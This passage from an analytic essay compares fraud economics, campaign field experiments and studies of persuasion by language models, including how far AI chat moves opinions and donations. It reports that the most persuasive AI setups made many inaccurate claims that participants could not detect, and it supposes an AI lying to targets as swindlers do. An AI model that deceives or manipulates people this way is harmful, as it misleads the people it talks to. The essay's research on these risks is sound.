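Herley's model also offers some support for the view that most people are vulnerable. He imagines 10,000 frauds, each of which works on a different 1 in 10,000 people, so everyone would fall for one of them. But when the gain is 20 times the cost and the clues are as good as in the earlier example, the most profitable strategy catches fewer than 1 percent of people. A low rate of victims therefore doesn't prove that few people are vulnerable.

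If conversation becomes 500 times cheaper, the same formulas imply that the most profitable strategy would catch about 82 percent of people, again with no gain in skill. This is a property of the model and not a forecast, because the swindler would approach each person about 1,800 times on average, and real people would presumably stop trusting strangers long before that. But it does show that the cost of conversation alone could keep most of a vulnerable population safe.

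Something like this may already be starting in computer crime. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models let attackers target products with thousands of users instead of millions, and tailor a ransom demand to the contents of each victim's device. The paper found some of these attacks still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models got cheaper. Cheaper models would also make it affordable to write a fraud for one kind of person, or for one person.

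Fraud records alone can't show, though, whether real people resemble Herley's imagined population.

### The same average from very different effects

Experiments also count the people the persuader fails to convince, but they usually report an average, which can hide the kind of person a swindler looks for.

Suppose two populations rate a policy from 0 to 100. In the uniform population, a persuader moves everyone by 1 point. In the uneven one, he moves 1 percent of people by 80 points and the other 99 percent by 0.2 points. The average effect in the uneven population is also about 1 point (0.01 × 80 + 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.998).

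*Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) shows several patterns of individual effects that share the same average, including one in which the effect is usually zero but large for a few people. It also describes a doctor who was planning a drug trial and hoped to raise survival by 25 percentage points. Each patient either survives or dies, so that figure can only describe a group. If 30 percent of patients would survive untreated, the drug might save 250 people in every 1,000, while 300 would live and 450 would die with or without it. It might instead save 350 people and kill 100, and the average effect would be the same.

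The average also depends on "who is being averaged over", as Gelman and colleagues put it. Researchers who want a clear result can restrict a trial to the patients most likely to respond. They will usually find a larger average effect, but they can't expect the same result in everyone else. Swindlers select their victims in a similar way, for profit. If a swindler screened the uneven population until half of those left were susceptible, the average effect would rise from 1 point to about 40, even though neither the persuader nor anybody's susceptibility had changed.

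### Looking for the few in an experiment

Each participant is in either the treated group or the control group, so nobody knows what a treated person would have answered without the treatment. Researchers therefore can't find the susceptible people by checking who moved. A treated person who gives a policy a rating of 95 may have moved by 80 points or may have strongly supported the policy all along.

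Researchers can instead compare how spread out the answers are. If the persuader moves everyone by the same amount, the spread doesn't change. If he moves people by different amounts, it usually does. Nestler and Salditt (2024), in *Comparing type 1 and type 2 error rates of different tests*, give the formula for effects that are unrelated to people's starting views:

variance in the treated group = variance in the control group + variance of the effects

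The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose the standard deviation is 30 without any persuasion, so the variance is 900. In the uneven population, the effects have a variance of about 63, which raises the treated group's variance to about 963 and its standard deviation to about 31.

With 1,000 people in each group, the difference between the two standard deviations has a standard error of about 1, so chance alone would typically produce a gap about as large as the true difference, which is also about 1. A conventional test would detect the true difference less than one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would take more than 7,000 people per group. Nestler and Salditt simulated several kinds of test and found that all of them had a low chance of detecting a real difference in small and moderate samples, even when effects varied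 substantially.

An experiment of this size would also have trouble detecting the average effect, because the standard error of the average would be about 1.3 points, larger than the 1-point effect. To detect that effect four times in five, an experiment would need about 14,000 people per group, which would usually be enough to reveal the extra spread as well. But even an experiment that large would miss a rarer group. If one person in a thousand moves by 80 points and everyone else by 0.92, the average is again 1 point, and the standard deviation rises only from 30 to 30.1.

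The formula's assumption that effects are unrelated to starting views is also a serious problem on a scale with fixed ends, because only someone who starts at 20 or below can move up by 80 points. If the population's average is 50 and the susceptible 1 percent go from 10 to 90, they end up as far from 50 as they began. The spread hardly changes, so comparing spreads would not reveal them, however large the experiment was.

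Large differences in how people respond to a treatment can even reduce the spread of outcomes. Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, reanalysed a trial of online therapy for depression. After four months the standard deviation of the depression scores was 11.2 in the therapy group and 13.5 in the control group. The therapy seems to have worked best for the people with the worst depression, which brought the scores closer together, although the evidence for a difference in spread was weak. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* warns that a wider spread in the treated group can also mislead, since it can come from people dropping out or from the way researchers measure the outcome.

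Some tests are better at finding rare, large effects. *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null* (2021) describes one that the statistician Paul Rosenbaum proposed for "uncommon-but-dramatic" responses. The test takes every possible subset of, say, ten participants and counts how often the highest score belongs to a treated person. Larger subsets give more weight to the most extreme scores, where a few very susceptible people are most likely to show up.

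Such tests can give conflicting results. In *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics*, Kim, Su and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment on teacher training. Their method, which combines several tests, suggested that about half of the trained teachers had benefited, but a single test could have suggested that only a small minority had.

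A simpler solution is to choose an outcome that almost never happens without persuasion. Suppose 1 percent of 1,000 treated people wire their savings to a stranger and no one in an equally large control group does. If the message had no effect, the chance that all ten of these people would land in the treated group is about one in a thousand. Ten people who give away their savings are much easier to detect than ten people whose opinions change by 80 points among a thousand varied opinions. This is a large part of why fraud seems so much more powerful than political persuasion, although experimenters can't take people's savings to test this.

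### What an average can rule out

A small average effect limits how many people a persuader can have moved a long way. If he moves people by 1 point on average and pushes no one the other way, he can't have moved more than 1.25 percent of them by 80 points or more, because those people alone would bring the average above 1. The limit is looser if some people react against him. He could move 5 percent of people by 80 points if he also drove the other 95 percent about 3 points in the opposite direction. So a small average allows extreme effects on a few people, but it rules out extreme effects on most people unless there is also a large backlash.

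Extreme effects on a few people put no comparable limit on the effects on everyone else. A persuader who moved 1 percent of people by 80 points may have moved the other 99 percent by nothing, for an average effect of 0.8 points, or by 70 points each, for an average of about 70.

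## Field experiments on political campaigns

By 2017, American political scientists had spent about two decades working with campaigns to contact randomly chosen voters and not others. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing studies with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in general elections, based on these 49 studies, was zero.

### Pooling 49 studies

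The older studies, most of them randomised trials, covered mail, phone calls, home visits, flyers, and television and online advertising. Kalla and Broockman also asked other researchers for unpublished work, since studies that find no effect often go unpublished. They expressed each result in percentage points of vote share, so an effect of 1 means one more voter in a hundred chose the campaign's candidate.

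Where possible, they used the effect on people the campaign reached. Suppose canvassers find a quarter of the voters on their list at home, and support across the whole list rises by 1 point. If the visits had no effect on people who were out, they raised support by 4 points among those who answered. This kind of estimate can't be near zero merely because few people opened the door.

In the older studies, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.29 to 0.55. Kalla and Broockman translate this as one voter persuaded in every 800, or one in 175 on the most optimistic reading.

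The older evidence on face-to-face conversation was imprecise, so the researchers ran their own studies with Working America, a canvassing organisation affiliated with the AFL-CIO labour federation. Working America first recruited voters by mail for online surveys on many subjects. Canvassers later knocked on these voters' doors, began every conversation the same way, and then gave either a pitch for a candidate or a placebo message. The pitch addressed whatever issue the voter had just called most urgent. The researchers compared only people who had come to the door, so they knew the treated voters had received the message.

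The experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign found an average effect of about a quarter of a point in the direction opposite to the one intended, with a standard error of about 1 point. All the studies of personal contact in this period, old and new, average 0.58 points, with an interval from −0.50 to 1.66.

Poor canvassing probably doesn't explain this, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. Voters in a primary choose between members of one party, so they can't use party labels to decide. Ballot measures usually lack party labels too, and campaign contact moved votes on them by an average of 3.2 points (1.4 to 5.0). Kalla and Broockman also report clear effects in primaries, but the interval around that 4.5-point average runs from −1.4 to 10.4, which includes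 zero.

The effect of campaign contact also depends on its timing. Four studies of general elections each measured the effect of early contact twice, and in three of them the campaign tried the same approach again close to the election. The effects are in percentage points.

| Campaign | Early contact, measured at once | Early contact, measured later | Late contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail, state legislature | 3.0 | −0.7 | 1.6 |
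| Television, Rick Perry for governor | 5.4 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Home visits, Ohio Senate race | 5.9 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Home visits, Washington state legislature | 5.8 | 1.9 | not measured |

Only the figures in the first column are statistically distinguishable from zero. The effect of Perry's advertisements disappeared within a week. But these four studies make early persuasion look more reliable than it is. Across all the older studies of early contact, the average immediate effect was 2.1 points, and the interval just includes zero.

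### Campaigns that looked for persuadable voters

Kalla and Broockman describe three cases in which a campaign may have changed votes shortly before a general election. In each, the campaign made an unusual effort to find receptive people and opposed a candidate with an unusual weakness.

Before the 2008 Senate election in Oregon, an abortion rights group surveyed voters and then wrote only to those who shared its position. Many of them hadn't realised that the Republican senator disagreed with them. The mailing corrected this mistake and moved votes by 3.9 points (1.2 to 6.6).

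Working America's first experiments in Ohio in 2016 found no lasting effect on average, but the organisation used the results to estimate which kinds of voter were most persuadable, and sent its canvassers to them. The later visits moved the presidential vote by an estimated 2.75 points (0.3 to 5.2). This estimate is less reliable than the experimental ones because it compares how opinion changed among people the canvassers did and didn't reach, and assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed alike.

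In North Carolina, Working America's canvassers left flyers that attacked the Republican governor over an unpopular law on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The visits seemed to win his opponent support among Black voters but lose him support among white voters. Working America then took many white voters off its list. Nobody had predicted the split, and without an experiment the organisation would have kept losing votes among some of the people it visited.

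Selecting targets produces larger effects in politics too. A campaign that has no average effect across its full list may gain 3 or 4 points among carefully chosen voters, just as a swindler's closing specialist does far better with screened targets than he would with the public. But even then, the contact does not change the votes of about 96 in every 100 selected voters. A campaign has only the voter file and perhaps one survey to select with, whereas a romance swindler can watch how someone responds for weeks and drop her if she hesitates.

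*What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters*, a brief for practitioners by Kalla and Broockman, reports a larger gain of 9.3 votes per 100 conversations in one targeted Senate race. The brief gives no margin of error. It also notes that converting an opponent can be worth two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains one. This may explain part of the difference from the paper's estimates. According to the paper, all three exceptions could be flukes. Anyone who searches enough elections and kinds of voter will find some group that appears to respond.

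### Advertisements tested in surveys

Campaigns spend much of their money on television ads, but field experiments on these ads are rare and expensive. Most of the evidence therefore comes from survey experiments.

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 of these experiments, run during the 2016 presidential campaign. Over 29 weeks, about 34,000 Americans watched one or two of 49 real campaign advertisements, or one for car insurance, then answered a short survey. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of the candidate by 0.049 points on a 1 to 5 scale, or about 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

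These experiments largely remove the problem of people not noticing campaign advertisements. More than nine in ten treated participants recalled seeing one, and they answered the questions immediately afterwards, so the experiments should, if anything, overstate the effect of advertisements seen at home. Nickerson and Rogers (2020), in *Campaigns Influence Election Outcomes Less than You Think*, make this argument about research that isolates one element of a campaign from the distractions of real politics.

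Campaigns and researchers may leave their failures out of the published record. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by analysing every eligible test that Democratic and allied campaigns ran through the company Swayable in 2018 and 2020. The archive holds 146 survey experiments on 617 advertisements, with more than 500,000 respondents. Respondents watched an advertisement or a public service announcement and then rated, from 0 to 10, how likely they were to vote for a candidate. The table converts those ratings to a 0 to 100 scale. Its last column gives the average effect plus two standard deviations, which is roughly the effect of the best advertisement in forty if the effects follow a bell curve.

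| Elections | Average effect | Standard deviation between advertisements | Two standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, mostly Congress and state offices | 2.3 | 1.5 | 5.3 |
| 2020, offices below president | 1.2 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| 2020, president | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.4 |

The 2018 average is the least certain because people who saw the placebo were more likely to answer "no opinion", and the analysis excludes those answers. The pattern still resembles the one in the field experiments, with smaller effects where voters know the candidates better.

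Picking the right advertisement can roughly double a campaign's effect, which may decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues found that it's very hard to use theory to predict which advertisement will work best. Negative tone, emotion, testimonials and new facts did little to predict an advertisement's effect, and the features that worked in 2018 often failed in 2020. Their simulations suggest that campaigns should spend over a tenth of their media budgets on testing.

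The small spread in the advertisements' effects is weak evidence that skill hardly matters. The same industry made all of the advertisements, under the same limits of length and taste, so they cover a narrow range of skill. We can learn little from them about what a much better persuader could do in thirty seconds, and even less about what one could do in a month.

### Conversations with lasting effects

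Canvassers have had more success changing attitudes towards groups of people. In a method organisers call deep canvassing, they ask a voter about his own experiences, tell stories and listen without judging, instead of only arguing their case.

Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested the method in Miami. They randomly assigned voters to a conversation about transgender people or one about recycling, and followed up with the 501 who came to the door. In the conversation about transgender people, which lasted about ten minutes, canvassers asked voters to remember a time when others had judged them for being different and to consider whether transgender people might feel the same. Afterwards, these voters rated transgender people about 10 points more warmly on a 0 to 100 scale than the recycling group did. The groups still differed in the last survey, three months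 later.

The conversations also raised support for a law against discrimination, but this effect took longer to appear. The first two follow-up surveys showed no difference. At six weeks the researchers added a definition of "transgender" to the question, and treated voters then scored 0.36 higher on a scale from −3 to 3. Everyone then watched an advertisement attacking such laws. Support fell in both groups, but the gap remained and was 0.30 at three months.

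Larger trials found smaller effects. *Reducing exclusionary attitudes through interpersonal conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2019) reports three experiments with 6,869 voters in seven places. Doorstep conversations about unauthorised immigrants improved attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations for at least four months. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects of 0.08 and, when the conversations were by phone, 0.04. If answers on a 0 to 100 scale have a standard deviation of 30, then 0.08 is 2.4 points, or about a quarter of the shift in warmth in Miami. The measures aren't identical, but three trials with thousands of voters are a better guide to the size of effect to expect from a new programme than one trial with 501.

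Deep canvassing provides the best field evidence that a personal conversation can change people's views for months, but conversation alone doesn't explain the effect. In the immigration experiment, otherwise identical conversations that kept the arguments but left out the exchange of stories had no detectable effect. *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice* (Kalla and Broockman, 2023) compares different kinds of story, and its evidence favours "perspective-getting", or hearing about the experiences of someone in the other group.

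These trials also don't show that the method would work on a presidential vote. The deep canvassers differed from Working America's canvassers in both technique and subject, and the subject may explain much of the difference in their results. Many of the Miami voters apparently didn't know what "transgender" meant, while nearly everyone knew who Donald Trump was by November 2016.

### Limits of persuasion and limits of the setting

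Several things keep political effects small, and only some of them would hold back a persuader who had months of someone's attention.

The setting limits a campaign's reach, since most people throw away the leaflet, leave the room during the advertisements or aren't at home when the canvasser calls. This lowers what a campaign gets for its money, but it can't explain Working America's results, because those come from people who stood at the door and listened.

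Rival campaigns are another limit of the setting. Contrary to a common theory, Kalla and Broockman point out that the two sides' persuasion can't cancel out to zero in their experiments, because the opposing campaign doesn't know which voters are in the treated group and so can't aim its replies at them. Competition could still matter if voters have heard both sides so often by election day that another visit adds nothing. Swindlers avoid this problem by keeping the victim away from anyone who might contradict them.

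It is harder to tell whether party loyalty is a limit on persuasion itself. A Republican might never vote for a Democrat, whatever he learned, or he might hold firm because he has already heard and weighed everything the canvasser can tell him. Broockman and Kalla (2023), in *When and Why Are Campaigns' Persuasive Effects Small*, tested these explanations in four survey experiments with 113,742 people during the 2020 presidential campaign. Messages about Joe Biden, whom voters knew less well, had much larger effects than messages about Trump. Specific facts also had larger effects than vague attacks. Voters absorbed bad news about Trump's record on a particular subject, but it hardly changed their overall view of him.

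This supports the second explanation and helps to reconcile the campaign results with the success of fraud. A campaign runs short of facts that are new, true and important. Donnie could invent as many claims as he needed, and Jean Booth knew nothing about him beforehand to weigh against them. An AI that lied about strangers, investments or private events might face little more resistance than he did. One that tried to change people's minds about a president they had watched for four years would still have to overcome what they already knew, and cleverness may not help much with that.

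Fading can be either kind of limit. If an advertisement works for a week, a persuader in constant contact could repeat it. But in the Ohio Senate race, the later visits had no detectable effect even at first, so repetition had no detectable effect to renew. Some effects of deep canvassing last for months without further contact.

Most of these experiments also measure the effect of one extra contact on top of everything else voters see and hear, and many contacts might have a larger combined effect. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) tested an eight-month online advertising programme in 2020 that cost $8.9 million and urged voters to reject Trump for Biden. The programme neither raised nor lowered turnout on average. However, it mainly aimed to change whom people voted for, and the experiment measured whether they voted at all.

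The strongest evidence for a low ceiling on political persuasion comes from Working America's randomised experiments close to the 2016 election. Able persuaders spoke to voters who listened, yet the researchers detected no effect on average. Only the later visits to specially chosen voters seem to have moved anyone, and the researchers studied those visits with a weaker method. These results lower the likely ceiling for one honest conversation about famous candidates in the last weeks of a campaign. They have much less bearing on a long deception about something the target can't check.

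### Could a very responsive minority be hidden in the averages?

The average effect could be near zero even if a few people were extremely easy to persuade, as in the uneven population that moves by one point overall. Researchers have looked for variation in the effects of political persuasion, mostly by comparing groups.

Coppock and colleagues found that the effects of advertisements differed little between Democrats, Republicans and independents, between contested and safe states, between early and late advertisements, or between attacks and promotions. Independents, whom campaigns often consider especially persuadable, changed their views about as much as everyone else. Democrats responded more to advertisements for their own side, by about 0.1 on the five-point scale, but Republicans did not.

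Four formal tests checked whether the effects varied more than chance would allow. The test of candidate ratings across groups of voters clearly showed that they did. The other three were not significant at the usual 0.05 level, with p-values of 0.09, 0.07 and 0.0961. The article prints the last value as 0.96, which would suggest remarkably uniform effects, but the *Errata* correct it. All three results came close to significance, so it would be wrong to conclude that everyone responds alike.

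Coppock and colleagues claim, more carefully, that the variation is small. They estimate that the effects on voting intentions have a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, both between experiments and between groups of voters. Even an unusually responsive group would change its ratings of candidates by only about 0.35 on the five-point scale, or 9 points out of 100. This is good evidence against the idea that advertisements strongly persuade one large, recognisable group while repelling another.

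The study is weak evidence against a small persuadable minority spread across all the groups. If 1 percent of Democrats, 1 percent of Republicans and 1 percent of independents would change their vote after any well-made advertisement, each group would move by 1 point, and a comparison between them would find no difference. The study also didn't measure personality or interest in politics, which might have identified these people.

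Comparing how spread out the answers are can sometimes reveal a few large effects, but it doesn't help with votes, because the spread of a yes-or-no outcome depends entirely on the average. Two groups in which 51 percent support a candidate have the same spread, no matter how the voters came to support him.

The averages do limit how large the minority could be. The upper end of the interval for Coppock and colleagues' estimate is about 2 points, so if an advertisement pushes nobody the other way, it probably changes the voting intentions of no more than about 2 people in 100. But some people do get pushed the other way, as in North Carolina, so the number of converts could be higher.

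Two percent, though small for a campaign, would be a high success rate for a fraud. The complaint records suggest that perhaps two in every thousand older Americans lose more than $100,000 to fraud in a year. If equally few voters would vote however a skilled canvasser asked, they would add 0.2 percentage points to the average effect, which is well within Kalla and Broockman's interval around zero.

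## Controlled conversations with language models

A 15-minute text conversation with a language model moves political opinions much further than a campaign advertisement does, at least among paid research participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured the effect in four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, which they reported in June 2026 in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. They have since added a follow-up survey and retitled the paper *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

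### AI against human persuaders

In three of the experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A computer randomly assigned each participant to an AI, a human, or a control conversation in which ChatGPT discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

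The laypeople who served as persuaders came from Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Another 1,154 Prolific workers competed in a four-round tournament, and roughly the top tenth received an invitation to the main experiment. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the proposals that every human persuader argued for, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers worked for a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performer in every group except the ordinary laypeople won £1,000.

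| Persuader | Number of people | Effect compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI's own effect was about 13 points. (Its lead over the coached debaters comes from a single experiment and the other figures from all three together, so the last row adds up to slightly more.)

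The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI. The tool also showed them how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but any gain in persuasion was too small to distinguish from chance.

The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Without those limits, the AI got through several times as much material before the conversation ended, but there is no sign that it chose its words better than a champion debater.

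Human persuaders differed little from one another. Hackenburg and colleagues put the standard deviation between persuaders of the same kind at about 0.7 points. The best individual estimate, for one of the coached debaters, was 9.9 points, against an average of 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. Most people had only ten or twenty conversations, so the researchers' method pulls individual estimates towards the group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But only three of the 318 unadjusted estimates looked significantly better than the AI's, and chance alone would have produced about 16.

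The AI beat the average debater by more than six of those standard deviations. Someone who had studied only the humans might have concluded that skill hardly matters and that a short conversation can achieve about ten points at most. A narrow spread among human persuaders is therefore poor evidence of a low ceiling, because they may all share a limit, such as typing speed, that has nothing to do with the listener.

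The narrow spread also fits the view that a swindler's success depends more on which victims he finds and how long he keeps them involved than on rare talent. This is only weak evidence, since arguing about policy and running a romance fraud may require different skills.

### Many claims, some of them false

The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the slowed-down AI about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with AI, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in average effect. The relationship is logarithmic, so each extra claim adds less than the one before. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and humans was no longer detectable. Participants rated the slowed-down AI's arguments as much weaker and said they had learned less from it. Their ratings of how well it understood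 them fell only about half as much.

These results are good evidence that information explains the AI's lead, but nobody varied only the number of claims. A slower AI, for example, also gives people more time to think of objections.

Other evidence on information is mixed. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Telling a model to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, 27 percent more than telling it only to be as persuasive as it could. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tried the same instruction on seven newer models with 19,145 people and found no overall benefit. It seemed to help Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok a little, but with OpenAI's GPT-5 the share of people won over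 fell from 20 to 11 percentage points. In these conversations, citing sources and numbers had no detectable link to how much people changed their views, while suggesting a concrete action, such as calling a representative, had the strongest link. That too is a correlation, and a model may suggest action mainly to people who already seem convinced.

In the conditions that *The Levers* identified as most persuasive, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. Participants seemed unable to tell, as Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

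*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found that one model was slightly less persuasive when told to use fabricated information than when given the ordinary instruction to use facts, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. An invented statistic also adds little to an argument about housing or tax, because plenty of real ones would persuade nearly as well. By contrast, no true fact about Donnie would have persuaded Jean Booth to send her rent money, so an experiment on policy opinions can't show how much deception adds to fraud.

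### Training, size and personal data

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* found moderate gains in persuasion between generations of models. If the gains were steep, we could infer little about the ceiling from today's averages.

The most successful training method used a second model, trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3-point effect of openly available models, but only 0.6 points to the 9.8-point effect of commercial models, which their developers had already trained extensively. The largest gain from persuasion training in any comparison was 51 percent.

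A model's size mattered less than how it was trained after the initial stage. Each tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. At that rate, a model trained with a hundred times the computing power of the best models of early 2025 would add about 3.2 points to their 10.6. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage.

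Personal data hardly made the models more persuasive. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others on details such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.4 points, and no method added more than 1. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that messages tailored to the recipient weren't clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

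These results are evidence against the idea that an AI with someone's profile can find an argument they can't resist. They are weaker evidence about a persuader who has talked to someone every day for months. A swindler learns when his target is lonely and how much she has in the bank, and he uses this to decide whom to pursue, what story to tell and when to ask for money. The models in these experiments didn't make such choices, because the researchers had assigned the person and the proposal.

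Conversation made a clearer difference. A chat with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than a 200-word message by the same model, and the gain was 52 percent for the larger GPT-4.5. But models told to imitate deep canvassing, a style of conversation that had worked in door-to-door visits, were less persuasive than models given no advice. Perhaps the method depends on a human visitor, or suits attitudes to groups of people better than opinions on policy.

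The researchers also estimated that combining the best model, training, prompt and personal data they had tested would have an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. This estimate reflects only the best combination of what was available in early 2025, though it is sometimes the closest thing to a ceiling in discussions of AI persuasion. For comparison, if people start at an average of 50, a persuader who brought everyone to complete agreement would have an effect of 50 points.

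Newer models haven't come much closer to that. Hackenburg and colleagues moved opinions by about 13 points with models as recent as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a shift of 12.6 points in a July 2026 experiment with a model called GPT-5.6, on issues chosen because people had proved persuadable on them. The experiments differ in issues, conversation length and method, so the comparison is loose. It gives no sign that short conversations become dramatically more persuasive as models improve, though a rating scale with fixed ends would hide part of any improvement.

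### Famous candidates and less familiar questions

Campaigns had the least effect on opinions of candidates voters already knew well, and AI seems to face the same difficulty. In an experiment by Lin and colleagues before the 2024 American election, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that support moved by 2 to 3 points on a 0 to 100 scale. That is larger than the 1.2 points Coppock and colleagues found for advertisements, but much smaller than the effects on policy proposals.

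The same team got much larger effects elsewhere. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, and opinions on legalising psychedelic drugs in an American state by roughly 10 to 14 points. Canadians and Poles presumably knew their candidates too, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Party loyalty may be stronger in the United States, or there may be nothing new to say about Trump.

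Chen and colleagues compared AI with campaign material. A conversation with AI raised the share of people in favour of letting illegal immigrants qualify for cheaper state college tuition by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for AI and 5.9 for an advertisement, although the advertisement figure came from an earlier experiment that the researchers reweighted to match their new sample.

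The AI had an advantage, because a 30-to-60-second video can't hold as much argument as a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote over 600 words. The video's 13.5-point gain in the survey is at least as informative, because campaign contact on ballot measures moved votes by only about 3 points in the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman pooled. This suggests that something about the survey, the issue or the question made opinions easy to move, which would have raised the AI's 20-point gain too.

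### Who moved, and how far

Hackenburg and colleagues divided their participants by 14 demographic, political and psychological traits, which gave 49 overlapping groups. The AI significantly outperformed the humans in 45 of them, usually by 3 to 10 points. Its full effect was larger, because these figures measure only its lead over the humans. If humans moved the most responsive group by 7 or 8 points, about as far as they moved people in general, the AI moved it by less than 20. That is a big effect for a political conversation, but far short of persuading someone to hand over her savings.

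The AI's lead was largest among people who started out opposed. It was 8.7 points for someone a quarter of the way up the range of initial opinions and 3.7 for someone three-quarters of the way up. Part of this difference arises because a person who begins at 90 can rise only 10 points. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, followed 770 people through four waves of conversations on subjects such as climate change and misinformation. They concluded that the persuasion worked through trust in AI and emotional appeals. The "only" in their title is hard to reconcile with an advantage in 45 of 49 groups. Susceptible people may well change their views more than others, but a sample of 770 can easily be too small to detect a shift of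 a few points among the rest.

This evidence doesn't rule out a small minority who would do almost anything a persuader asked. If they were as common as the older Americans with the largest fraud losses, about two in a thousand, the Hackenburg experiments would have included only about 14 of them in total, too few for a comparison of groups to detect. The average effect was also larger than in the campaign studies, which leaves more room for extreme effects. An average of 13 points could in principle come from 16 percent of people moving by 80 points and everyone else not moving at all. That is unlikely because the effect appeared broadly across groups, but a much smaller share of people could still have moved that far.

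The same conversations sound far more dramatic when reported as conversions, with 48 percent of initial opponents ending up in support. If opponents' ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 50 and the AI raised each of them by 20 points, everyone who started above 30 would cross the midpoint. Then 40 percent would count as converts, even though nobody had moved by more than a fifth of the scale. Some opponents would also have crossed the midpoint after a neutral chat. It is more useful to compare the 48 percent with the human persuaders' 24 to 34 percent.

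### Ten months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited their participants back, and 2,782 rated the same proposals again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero.

Much of the fading probably happens early. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, and Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained after a month in the American election experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 14 percent remained after ten months. The people and issues differed, so the figures don't show how a single effect fades over time.

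A lasting shift of about 2 points is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers or careless clicking, so some people did change their minds. Deep canvassers achieved a similar shift in the larger trials, about 2.4 points, which lasted at least four months. But most of the AI's large immediate effect was temporary.

How much this fading lowers the ceiling depends on what the persuader wants. Someone who needs a vote next year has to overcome it, but a swindler can ask for money while his victim still believes him, and write again the next day. Participants in these experiments received no regular reminders from the AI, so the results can't show whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect.

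### Pounds and petitions

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. A conversation with a canvasser raised donations by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and one with AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

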